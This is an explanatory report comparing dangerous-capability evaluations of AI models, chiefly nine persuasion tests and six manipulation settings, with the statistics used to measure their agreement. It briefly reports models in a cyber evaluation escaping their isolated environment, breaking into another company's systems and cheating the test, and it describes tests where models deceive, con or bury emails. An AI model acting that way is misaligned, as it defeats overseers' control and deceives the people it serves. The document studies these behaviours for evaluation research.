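# Do Dangerous-Capability Tests Agree? Comparing Evaluation Methods Across AI Models and Risk Domains

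## Kinds of dangerous-capability test and how their agreement is measured

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The usual risk domains are biology, chemistry, cyberattack, persuasion and autonomy (acting for long stretches without human direction). Developers run these tests before releasing a model, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own, and academic researchers publish many more. Some of the results are used in regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, commits providers of the most capable models to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation.

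None of these domains has a standard testing method. A method consists of a task, a set-up, a scorer and a metric, and two teams that both report on "biology" may differ on all four. This hardly matters if different methods rank the same models in the same order, because evaluators can then use the cheapest one. Otherwise, a model's rank depends on who tested it and how.

### Five kinds of test

An undated explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides safety evaluations into those that examine only a model's outputs and those that examine the model's effect on people and other systems. Both kinds measure proxies. Evaluators can't carry out a biological attack to test whether a model would help, so they measure things like correct answers about virology or hours saved in planning.

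Knowledge questions are the simplest proxy for dangerous capability. Evaluators give every model the same questions, often in multiple-choice form, and count the correct answers. CSET gives GPQA and WMDP as examples, two question sets that evaluators use to test what chatbots know about chemistry and biology. Because the questions are fixed and a program can mark the answers, one team can rank dozens of models. The scores measure factual knowledge and some reasoning. They don't measure whether a user could have found the same facts with a web search, whether a user could act on them, or whether the model could complete a long task. Scores can also be misleadingly high when developers tune a model to the benchmark or when the questions have leaked into its training data.

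An automated agent task gives the model a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and a scaffold, which is software that provides tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A program then checks the result, and the score is the share of tasks completed or the length of task the model can manage. These tasks test planning, tool use and recovery from errors, but they usually leave out alert human defenders and anything that requires hands or materials. The score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and user expertise as causes of large differences in performance. It also describes a July 2026 disclosure by OpenAI that models in an internal cyber evaluation had left their isolated environment,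 broken into systems of the company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Their scores on the intended tasks would have been a poor measure of the cyber skills they plainly had.

In adversarial-dialogue tests, one side of a conversation works against the other. Sometimes the model under test is the aggressor. For example, it may play a con artist while a second language model plays the target, who has a hundred dollars and can give it away or keep it. In other set-ups, an automated attacker presses the model under test over several turns for help it should withhold. The score may come from a rule (such as whether the target gave away the money), the target's own report of its beliefs, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades the transcript. Unlike a single question, dialogue can capture persistence and adaptation. However, a simulated target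 may yield to arguments that would not persuade a person, or resist arguments that would.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand and change their approach as they find its weak points. They typically try to get past the model's restrictions, though CSET warns that "red-teaming" has acquired several meanings, and it can also cover experts who explore what an unrestricted model knows. The result is often a written judgement with a list of successful attacks. Red-teamers find routes that no fixed test includes, but their work is hard to standardise because the outcome depends partly on their expertise, their mood on the day and how they work together. When different teams examine two models, their reports give weak grounds for saying which model is worse.

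Human uplift trials come closest to measuring what matters most for policy. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as the internet, and a trial measures it by giving one group of participants the model and another group only those resources. CSET distinguishes results that lower the barrier to misuse, by making a task quicker or easier, from results that raise the ceiling, by making a more dangerous outcome possible. Participants vary widely, and in a study of biological attack planning that CSET cites, differences in expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model was. Results also depend on the endpoint. CSIS reports, from separate trials, a clear gain in writing good protocols but no significant gain in completing laboratory work. A trial that compares a single model with the internet estimates uplift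 but does not rank models, which makes its results harder to compare with those of other methods.

### Ability, willingness, propensity and safeguards

Suppose a tester asks a model to write a fraudulent message from a bank. Ability is how convincing the message is when the model tries. Willingness is whether it tries when asked. Propensity is how often the model would resort to fraud if the tester had only told it to raise money and left the means open. Safeguards are the trained refusals and outside filters that stop a model from giving harmful help. Trained refusals lower willingness, while a filter can block a message the model was willing to write.

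Many scores mix a model's ability with its willingness to use it. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), which compares nine persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, points out that these tests instruct the model to persuade, so a low score can come from a poor persuader or from a good one that refused. What the score measures therefore depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. Scoring them as zero shows how the model would perform for a customer. Dropping them gives a measure closer to ability, although the remaining attempts may be unrepresentative. Developers can also test a version of the model from before its final safety training, which outsiders generally cannot do.

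Each of these choices can be appropriate, depending on the threat. A test of what a criminal could do with an ordinary account should include the model's safeguards. But a low score caused by refusals is not reassuring if the concern is someone who can remove those safeguards.

### Agreement on order and agreement on a threshold

Two tests can rank models in the same order and still lead to opposite decisions. Suppose three models score 80, 60 and 40 on a question set and 30, 20 and 10 on an agent task. The order is the same, but if the danger line is 50 on both tests, two models cross it on the question set and none crosses it on the agent task. Tests can also lead to the same decisions when they rank models in reverse order. If three models score 90, 88 and 86 on one test and 86, 88 and 90 on another, all three are far above the line on both.

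Where to set a danger threshold depends on the outcome and the actor as well as the model. CSIS describes a threshold as the point beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor, and notes that a novice, a trained expert and a state laboratory start at different distances from it. A test score does not show how far an actor is from the threshold until someone has worked out which obstacle the model removes for that actor. Correlations between rankings, the main tool for comparing tests, do not take thresholds into account.

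### The statistics of agreement

Rankings are convenient because tests score in incompatible units: dollars, percentages, minutes, grades from one to five. Spearman's ρ compares the places that each model takes on two tests. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, provided there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Ties are common in dangerous-capability tests because several models may score zero. Analysts then give the tied models the average of the ranks they occupy and compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks.

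Kendall's τ counts pairs of models instead. Let C be the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Again without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

A τ of 0.33 means that the tests agree on two pairs for every one they disagree on. A variant, τ_b, adjusts the denominator for ties.

For more than two tests at once there is Kendall's W. Add up the ranks that each model receives across m tests, and let S be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then

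W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W runs from 0 to 1, and interpreting it requires knowing the number of tests, m. The average ρ over all pairs of tests equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so W is about 0.5 for two unrelated tests, which could be misread as "half agreement", and about 0.13 for eight unrelated tests.

One event can change these numbers sharply. In an invented example, two tests rank six models, A to F, in the same order, so ρ = 1. If A, the most capable, then refuses the second test, it scores zero and falls to last place on that test. The other five each move up one place, and ρ drops to about 0.14.

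| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/210 = 0.14. Kendall's τ falls less, to (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33, because ten of the fifteen pairs keep their order. W is 0.57. No model's ability has changed, and agreement is still perfect among the five models that took the second test. Refusals by the most capable models lower agreement most. If C had refused instead, ρ would have been 0.66, and if F had, ρ would have stayed at 1 because F was already last.

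A low correlation may also come from plain noise. Reliability is how closely a test reproduces its own results on new items or repeated runs, and the common way to estimate it is to split the test. Analysts divide the items at random into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Because half a test is noisier than a whole one, they then adjust the half-test correlation r_h upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula:

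r = 2r_h / (1 + r_h).

A correlation of 0.60 between halves thus gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full test. A single random split can overstate reliability by chance, so Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated the calculation over 100 splits for each of their tests. They took 0.80 as the conventional minimum for reliability.

A test is more reliable when it has more items and when the models it compares differ more. If true scores vary between models with variance s_b², and a single model's results vary from item to item with variance s_w², then the reliability of an average over k items is s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²/k). The same test can therefore look reliable on a varied set of models and unreliable on five models of nearly equal ability.

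Two noisy tests cannot correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. The correction for unreliability, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without the noise. It divides the observed value by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected ρ = ρ / √(r_a · r_b).

With an observed ρ of 0.50 and reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, the divisor is 0.72 and the corrected value is 0.69. The divisor is also the highest correlation one should expect to observe. Low reliabilities can push the corrected value above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so analysts cap it at 1.

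The correction accounts only for random error. In the six-model example, A refuses every item of the second test, so it comes last in both halves. Reliability is therefore high, and the correction barely changes ρ. High reliability combined with a low ρ points to a systematic difference between the tests, and consistent refusal is one possible cause.

Partial correlation addresses a different worry, which is that two tests may agree only because both follow general capability, the broad competence that standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following share. Let C now stand for a capability score. The partial correlation of tests a and b is

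ρ_ab·C = (ρ_ab − ρ_aC · ρ_bC) / √((1 − ρ_aC²)(1 − ρ_bC²)).

If two tests correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.80 and 0.70 with capability, their partial correlation is 0.04/0.43, or 0.09, so capability accounts for nearly all of their agreement. The tests may still be good, because more capable models may really be more dangerous, in which case the formula subtracts part of what the evaluator wanted to measure. The formula also removes only as much of general competence as the chosen benchmarks capture. With few models, controlling for any third variable shifts the figures somewhat, so Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the effect of controlling for capability with that of controlling for 2,000 random orderings instead.

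### How many models, and which

In all of these formulas, n is the number of models tested, which is usually very small. When two rankings are unrelated, the standard error of ρ is about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for 7 models, 0.30 for 12 and 0.27 for 15. Chance alone can produce values up to roughly two standard errors from zero, which means between about −0.52 and 0.52 for 15 models and up to about 0.8 for 7. Even a ρ of 0.7 between two tests of 7 models is therefore weak evidence that the tests are related at all.

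Adding questions to a test does not solve this, because it makes each model's score more precise without increasing the number of models. Averaging over many pairs of tests doesn't help much either, since every pair uses the same few models. Models from one developer may also share training data and refusal behavior, in which case they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling whole model families when computing margins of error.

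Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) give the fullest practical advice in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*. They analysed dozens of general-purpose benchmarks and more than 200 models. When they drew small sets of models at random, the standard deviation of τ between benchmarks was close to 0.25. For two popular chat benchmarks, LMSys Arena and MT-Bench, τ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were included. They recommend comparing benchmarks on at least ten models, preferably more, drawn at random from the whole range of sizes, architectures and training methods.

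They also found that benchmarks agree less on models of adjacent rank than on models drawn from the whole range, and almost never agree on the top three. When two models' scores are close, their order can easily reverse on another benchmark. They therefore recommend reporting agreement for groups of models adjacent in rank, for instance groups of 5, 10 and 20, as well as for the full set.

Fixed cut-offs for high agreement can also mislead. Some researchers call a correlation of 0.7 high and others require 0.8, but Perlitz and colleagues found that the Pearson correlation of scores runs about 0.2 above Kendall's τ for the same data, so a cut-off chosen for one statistic doesn't suit the other. They instead compare a benchmark's agreement with that of its peers. They also measure agreement against an average over many reference benchmarks, because the result can depend heavily on which single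 reference is chosen. The instruction-following benchmark Alpaca v2 had a τ of 0.82 with LMSys Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, though all three are supposed to measure similar abilities. Together, their recommendations cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

These were ordinary benchmarks with results up to January 2024, and the exact figures may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests. The advice on sampling also conflicts with what safety evaluators want. Regulators care mostly about the few models at the frontier, but tests can appear to agree closely across the whole range simply because they all rank small, old models below large, new ones. Agreement among frontier models alone is more relevant, but with five models the standard error is 0.5. It makes sense to report both figures and rely only lightly on the frontier one.

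### Convergent and discriminant validity

Even a precise correlation needs interpreting. Psychologists faced this problem with tests of personality and intelligence, and the classic treatment is *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct (the thing a test is meant to measure, as distinct from its score) correlate strongly, and discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs correlate less strongly. Campbell and Fiske required both, because a test can fail by correlating too strongly with tests meant to measure something else.

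Their central idea is that every test combines a trait with a method, and that the method itself affects the score. To separate the two, a researcher must measure several traits by several methods and tabulate all the correlations. For AI models, the smallest version has four tests: a question set and an agent task for biology, and the same pair for cyberattack. The two biology tests should correlate well above zero. The biology question set should also correlate more strongly with the biology agent task than with the cyber agent task, which shares neither its domain nor its format, or with the cyber question set, which shares only its format. Finally, the correlations among domains should show the same pattern whichever format is used, though this check is informative only with at least three domains.

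Real data often fail these requirements. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the word-association test. The ratings seem to have captured a general impression of each child far more than any particular virtue. Similarly, an LLM judge that gives higher scores to long, fluent answers could make cyber and biology scores agree if it graded both tests.

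They also remarked that whether something counts as method or trait depends on the tester's purpose. For example, refusals distort the score when a tester wants to know what a model could do if misused, but they are what a tester needs to measure when checking safeguards.

The scheme has known weaknesses. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that it relies on observed correlations, which mix true relations with measurement error, and that it came without significance tests. They propose using a statistical model to estimate the error-free correlations first, and demonstrate this on data from 18,047 people. A study of fifteen AI models has a far smaller sample. AI tests also rarely fill the table, since few teams have run every format in every domain on the same models.

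A more basic obstacle is the lack of a trustworthy test to compare others with. Psychologists ideally check a new test against one that has already been validated. Desai and colleagues observe that few if any AI benchmarks have passed such a check, so a new benchmark may agree with one that is itself invalid. They prefer to compare whole groups of benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. They also consider a low correlation ambiguous, because one of the tests may be faulty or the two may rest on different but equally defensible interpretations of the concept.

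High agreement between two tests does not show that they are right. Both may be tracking general capability. Perlitz and colleagues warn that strong models are strong at many tasks, so benchmarks can agree without measuring the same quality. The tests may also share a judge, a simulated target or a format, and therefore its errors. Or both may leave out the same hard step, as two biology question sets do when neither requires anyone to grow a culture. Campbell and Fiske treated independence between methods as a matter of degree, with reliability at one end (agreement between nearly identical methods) and validity at the other (agreement between very different ones). By that standard, if a question set and a laboratory trial rank models alike, that is much better evidence of validity than the same agreement between two question sets.

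Disagreement between tests can be more informative than agreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues argue that if two reliable tests rank the same models differently, over enough models to rule out chance, they cannot both be measuring the same thing. The correlation between the tests cannot show which one measures the danger better.

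## Nine persuasion tests run on the same fifteen models

Researchers have published many automated tests of persuasion, and people often assume they all measure the same capability. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this assumption by running nine of the tests on the same fifteen models. They chose tests with working public code and excluded tournaments, where a model's score depends on which other models take part.

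### The tasks and the shared set-up

Some of the nine tests require rational persuasion, which openly engages the other party's reasoning with arguments and evidence. The rest require manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for example through deception. In seven of the tests, a second language model plays the persuadee, the party the tested model tries to persuade.

| Test | Type | What the model has to do | Score | Reliability |
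|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Rational | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in the person's stated intention | 0.82 |
| Subjective Opinion | Rational | Win support for a debatable social or political claim | Change in the persuadee's rating of the claim | 0.98 |
| Rationale | Rational | Justify choosing one of two arguments on the same side of a debate | How often a judge prefers the text to one by GPT-4 | 0.97 |
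| Benign Request | Rational | Talk a resisting persuadee into a harmless request | A judge's rating of the attempt | 0.90 |
| Rewrite Text | Rational | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rating by a small model that learned from human judgements | 0.99 |
| MakeMeSay | Manipulation | Get the persuadee to say a secret codeword without noticing | Share of games won | 0.97 |
| MakeMePay | Manipulation | Play a con artist and get money from a persuadee who has $100 | Average number of dollars | 0.97 |
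| False Claim | Manipulation | Write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer | How often the persuadee then gives that answer | 0.98 |
| Mislead Debate | Manipulation | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Shift of the other two debaters towards it | 0.74 |

GPT-4.1-mini was the persuadee in every test, and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a test needed one. Neither was among the fifteen models under test. In the original versions of Reduce Meat, False Claim and Mislead Debate, each model had to persuade a copy of itself, so a gullible model could appear to be a good persuader. Using the same persuadee for every model prevents this. All fifteen models also received the same claims, questions and codewords.

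The models range from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, to five that the team treats as frontier models: Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5. Those five ran through their providers' services, and the other ten ran on local machines.

The team adapted the tests to a shared set-up and reran none of the nine in full original form, so the results describe the adapted tests rather than the published ones. For instance, it kept only the ethically neutral scenarios of Benign Request, because refusals of harmful requests would otherwise have dominated the score. Using the same persuadee and judge should, if anything, make the rankings more similar, since their quirks affect every test that uses them. But a weak persuadee could also make the best models hard to rank. If GPT-4.1-mini gives in to any competent argument, all strong persuaders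 score about the same and small chance differences decide which ranks first.

### Weak agreement, and none among the frontier models

Eight of the nine tests exceed the usual minimum reliability of 0.80. Mislead Debate falls short, apparently in large part because the team capped each debate message at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which cut some arguments off. When the team regenerated answers without the cap, reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one. The cap had changed how the models ranked, and details such as length limits are rarely reported with published scores.

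The eight reliable tests agree only weakly. The mean Spearman's ρ between pairs is 0.25, which corresponds to a Kendall's W of about 0.35, compared with about 0.13 for eight unrelated tests. The highest ρ for any pair is 0.73. Across all nine tests, seven different models come first, and Claude Fable 5.1 is first on two tests and last on another.

Noise explains little of the weak agreement. Correcting for unreliability raises the mean correlation only to 0.29, even though the team used the lower end of each reliability estimate, which makes the correction as large as possible. The choice of models adds more uncertainty, with a margin of error that runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so a different fifteen might have shown no agreement or a moderate amount.

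Most of the agreement comes from the weaker models. The mean ρ is 0.35 among the ten local models and 0.00 among the five frontier ones. Most tests rank the smallest models near the bottom but order the rest differently. Adding models of very different ability usually raises a correlation, but the mean ρ for all fifteen models is lower than for the ten local models alone. Some of the strong models must therefore fall to the bottom on some tests but not on others.

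The frontier figure is uncertain because any single correlation across five models has a standard error of 0.5. Dementaviciute and colleagues report an interval of −0.16 to 0.19 around the figure, but they calculated it by resampling test items, so it doesn't account for the choice of models. The tests don't rank these five models consistently, though they might agree better on another five frontier models.

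### How refusals lower agreement

In the main results, a refused or empty attempt scores zero. When the team recomputed every ranking without those attempts, the mean ρ rose from 0.252 to 0.342, and it rose in all 500 resamples of the test items. Direct refusals therefore lower agreement by about a quarter.

Refusals in a few combinations of model and test produce this effect. Only 7 of the 135 combinations have a refusal rate above a quarter, and six of those belong to two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and that one combination accounts for 0.054 of the 0.09. Nearly all the rest comes from MakeMePay, where both models refused almost every time. Readers of a published persuasion score may not learn about such refusals, because five of the seven academic papers behind the tests do not mention refusals.

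Models also decline indirectly, which matters more than outright refusal. In False Claim, a model has to write a misleading paragraph, for example to convince the reader of a wrong fact. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Counting both kinds of refusal, models declined between 12% of paragraphs (EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, from LG) and 84% (Claude Fable 5.1). Models that declined more often scored lower (correlation −0.81), so False Claim, as normally scored, largely tests whether a model is willing to write the paragraph.

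The False Claim ranking changes completely when it includes only the paragraphs that argue as asked. The models that decline most then appear to persuade best. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds 91% of the time, against a median of 63%, and the test's mean correlation with the other reliable tests rises from −0.26 to 0.38. Seven of the 28 pairs of reliable tests involve False Claim, so by rough arithmetic this change alone would raise the overall mean correlation from 0.25 to about 0.41. Indirect refusals in this test therefore reduce agreement more than direct refusals in all eight reliable tests do.

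The new ranking may not reflect ability alone, for two reasons. Claude Fable 5.1 declined so often that its score rests on roughly 210 of its 1,320 paragraphs, and those may be the ones with the least harmful falsehoods. GPT-4.1-mini also both decided which paragraphs supported the false claim and played the persuadee who read them, so the paragraphs it classed as supportive may be ones that were already likely to mislead it. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a swing from −0.26 to 0.38, but both could exaggerate it.

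Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from persuasive success, so that readers can tell ability from willingness.

### What general capability explains

The team measured general capability by averaging each model's scores on two standard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro for knowledge and reasoning and IFEval for following instructions. Subjective Opinion correlates with this average at 0.90, more strongly than with any other persuasion test, so it ranks these models much as an ordinary benchmark would. Rationale (0.65), Reduce Meat (0.63), Rewrite Text (0.58) and MakeMeSay (0.58) also correlate with capability, and Benign Request (0.50) may too. MakeMePay does not (−0.04), and False Claim correlates negatively (−0.57) because more capable models decline its task more often.

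Partial correlation shows how much two tests still agree once capability is removed. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate at 0.56 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.63 with capability. Putting these into the formula gives

(0.56 − 0.90 × 0.63) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.63²)) = −0.007 / 0.34 ≈ −0.02.

The team's own figure, from unrounded values, is −0.01. The two tests seemed to confirm each other moderately well, but they agree only in ranking capable models first.

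Removing capability can also reveal agreement. False Claim and Reduce Meat correlate at −0.11, and at −0.57 and 0.63 with capability, which gives

(−0.11 + 0.57 × 0.63) / √((1 − 0.57²)(1 − 0.63²)) = 0.249 / 0.638 ≈ 0.39.

So among models of similar capability, those that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. The overall rankings didn't show this because more capable models tend to rank higher on one test and lower on the other.

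The average moves less than the individual pairs because such shifts partly cancel out. The mean ρ over all 28 pairs falls from 0.252 to 0.152, a larger change than random orderings of the models usually cause (p = 0.01), and 21 of the pairs change significantly. The tests may still be sound, since persuading people takes competence, but agreement between two of them is weak evidence for a separate skill of persuasion.

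*CogManip* (2026), a newer manipulation test, gives a different picture of capability. It put thirteen models through 1,000 scenarios each, and an AI judge scored their use of fifteen manipulative strategies. The four highest scorers all had ratings above 1420 on Arena, a public leaderboard of general chat quality. GPT-5.4 was the only other model with a known rating above 1420, and it was not among the top four manipulators despite having the second-highest Arena rating of all. Stronger models may therefore manipulate more in some settings and decline to do so in others, but a pattern that holds for four of five models is thin evidence for a general rule.

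### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The nine tests split most clearly by type of task. The five rational persuasion tests correlate at 0.56 with one another. The three reliable manipulation tests correlate at 0.03 with one another and at 0.06 with the rational persuasion tests. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first or second on four of the five rational persuasion tests, but last or second to last on all three reliable manipulation tests.

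How the tests are scored seems to matter less. The team grouped them in eighteen ways, including by whether a judge, a fixed rule or the persuadee's own report produced the score, by the length of the conversation, and by what the persuadee stood to lose. For most of the groupings based on measurement or design, tests in the same group agreed no better than tests in different groups. With eighteen groupings, one or two will look significant by chance, and none remained significant after the team corrected for this. The p-value for grouping by task type rose from 0.036 to 0.39.

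The split may still be real, but eight tests are too few to tell. They can form groups of five and three in only 56 ways, so even the best possible split could not have had a p-value below about 0.018 before correction. The result also depends on how Benign Request is classified, because its aim is harmless but its prompt offers the model fifteen manipulative strategies. Dementaviciute and colleagues counted it as rational, in which case agreement within types exceeds agreement between types by 0.40. Other ways of counting give a difference of between 0.19 and 0.39.

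The split may also reflect general capability and refusals more than skill at manipulation. Removing the effect of capability cuts the gap from 0.40 to 0.13, and leaving out refused attempts cuts it to 0.16. This evidence suggests that the rational tests agree largely because nearly all models attempt them and the capable ones do better, while the manipulation tests disagree in large part because different models refuse different tasks.

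### Six models in six manipulation settings

A second comparison found even less agreement. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, built six settings and tested six models on 13,590 scenarios. In five of the settings, they varied how far the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, what the model stood to gain and how useful manipulation would be, rather than simply telling the model to manipulate. Most of their scores are therefore closer to measures of propensity than of ability.

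Bargaining counts how often a model overstates what a resource is worth to it. Village Commons measures how much it holds back from a shared pool while others contribute. In Sales, a buyer asks five factual questions about a product, and the score is the share of misleading or false answers. Committee records how far a model inflates its rating of a candidate it has a private tie to. In Debate, the model has to argue the false side of a question, and the score is its success in swaying a panel of simulated jurors. In Inbox Triage, the model learns from a hidden instruction that emails on a certain topic count against its performance, and the score reflects how many of them it buries.

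The team ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it. The mean ρ between pairs of the first five settings was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs were negatively correlated. This average excludes Inbox Triage, which the team added later to check predictions from the other five. The model that manipulated most in Debate manipulated least in Sales. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro held back nearly everything in Village Commons (0.997 out of 1) but gave misleading or false answers in Sales only 19% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B lied least often in Bargaining (under 10%) but buried emails most often in Inbox Triage.

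With only six models, however, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so even the most negative one, −0.60 between Debate and Village Commons, could be chance. Five unrelated rankings of six models would give a mean ρ within about 0.28 of zero most of the time. The mean of 0.055 is what one would expect if the settings had nothing in common, but it would also be unsurprising if they shared a weak ordering. Some scores also rest on little data, such as the 18 games per model in the permissive condition of Village Commons, and the resulting noise would reduce the correlations further.

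Zaman and colleagues offer an explanation for the disagreement that does not involve refusals. In Debate, Sales and Committee, where the model has to distort facts, its behaviour depended mainly on how difficult the task was without manipulation. In Bargaining, Village Commons and Inbox Triage, where it misrepresents what it will do or takes a manipulative action, instructions and incentives mattered more. The team preregistered its predictions for Inbox Triage, and the pattern held there. Across all six settings, however, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.106) once the analysis accounts for the small number of settings. If the explanation is right, a ranking depends on which conditions the tester chooses. For example, two models may behave similarly when the instructions forbid manipulation but very differently when they allow it.

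The near-zero correlations in the two comparisons therefore have different sources. The manipulation tests among the nine told each model to manipulate, so their scores mixed ability with willingness to obey. The six settings mostly recorded whether a model took an opportunity to manipulate. Neither comparison supports the idea that a model has one general level of manipulativeness that any reasonable test would detect.

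### Do simulated persuadees order models as people do?

All this evidence comes from simulations. Finding out whether people would order the models in the same way would require testing the same models on both simulated and human persuadees, which none of the studies in this section did. The evidence on this question is indirect and comes from studies of how simulated persuadees behave and from trials that compare models on people.

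Simulated persuadees seem to respond to different cues than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models with people in online discussions who had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. Both responded to the strongest cues, but people were swayed more by new content and assertive language, and models by formatting and how closely a reply stuck to the topic. Models also gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. A persuader that writes tidy, well-sourced replies could therefore do better with a simulated audience than a real one.

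In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people report their beliefs after every message in a conversation with GPT-5. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the others shifted early and then moved partway back. An ordinary language model playing the persuadee did not reproduce this pattern and was too easily swayed by a naive persuader. The team then built a simulated persuadee with an explicit network of related beliefs, which each message updates. An LLM judge rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real people and about 65 for the ordinary model. The judge is a rough measure, since it rated the simulation slightly above real people, but the gap to the ordinary model is wide. The choice of simulated persuadee also changed how frontier models ranked as persuaders.

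Dementaviciute and colleagues found the rankings less sensitive to the choice of persuadee when they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a Claude model on two tests. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 for Subjective Opinion and 0.83 for Benign Request. Repeating part of each test with the same persuadee had given 0.85 and 0.72, so the swap made little difference beyond ordinary noise. This suggests that the choice between these two language models matters little, but both may still differ from people in the same way. The persuadee's assigned character can also matter. In Reduce Meat, the rankings from an easily persuaded persona and a hard-to-persuade one correlate at −0.30.

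Human trials show some of the same patterns as the automated tests. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 25,982 people on political issues, most of them after they had read a short persuasive message written by a human or by one of 24 language models. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and their advantage largely disappeared once the team accounted for whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The best models of the time were not significantly more persuasive than one with seven billion parameters. Basic competence separated the weakest models from the rest, much as it seems to in the nine automated tests, and above that level size made little difference.

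The top models can differ more in conversations, though the differences do not simply follow size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6 points. Since the two versions are thought to be equal in size, the difference presumably comes from OpenAI's later training.

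*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives the most direct ranking of models by their effect on people. It compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the first experiment, four models ranked almost the same on immigration as on the minimum wage, and only the bottom two swapped places (ρ = 0.8, which is weak evidence with only four models). Every model agreed to argue its side, so refusals did not affect the results, but the wording of the prompt did. One version told the model only to persuade, and the other told it to persuade with information. The table gives the resulting increase in support for the model's side, in percentage points.

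| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

The ranking depends on the set-up even when the test uses human persuadees. GPT-4.1 ranks second with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.4. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so most gaps between neighbouring models mean little, but the fall in GPT-4.1's score is too large to dismiss as noise.

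Message length matters with people as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set frontier models against opponents who included world-champion debaters. In the first study, the models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the team limited the models to about 50 words per message and a human typing speed, the models lost 4.2 points and did no better than coached debaters. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across conditions the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. A length limit could therefore affect some models more than others, depending on how much each relies on making many claims.

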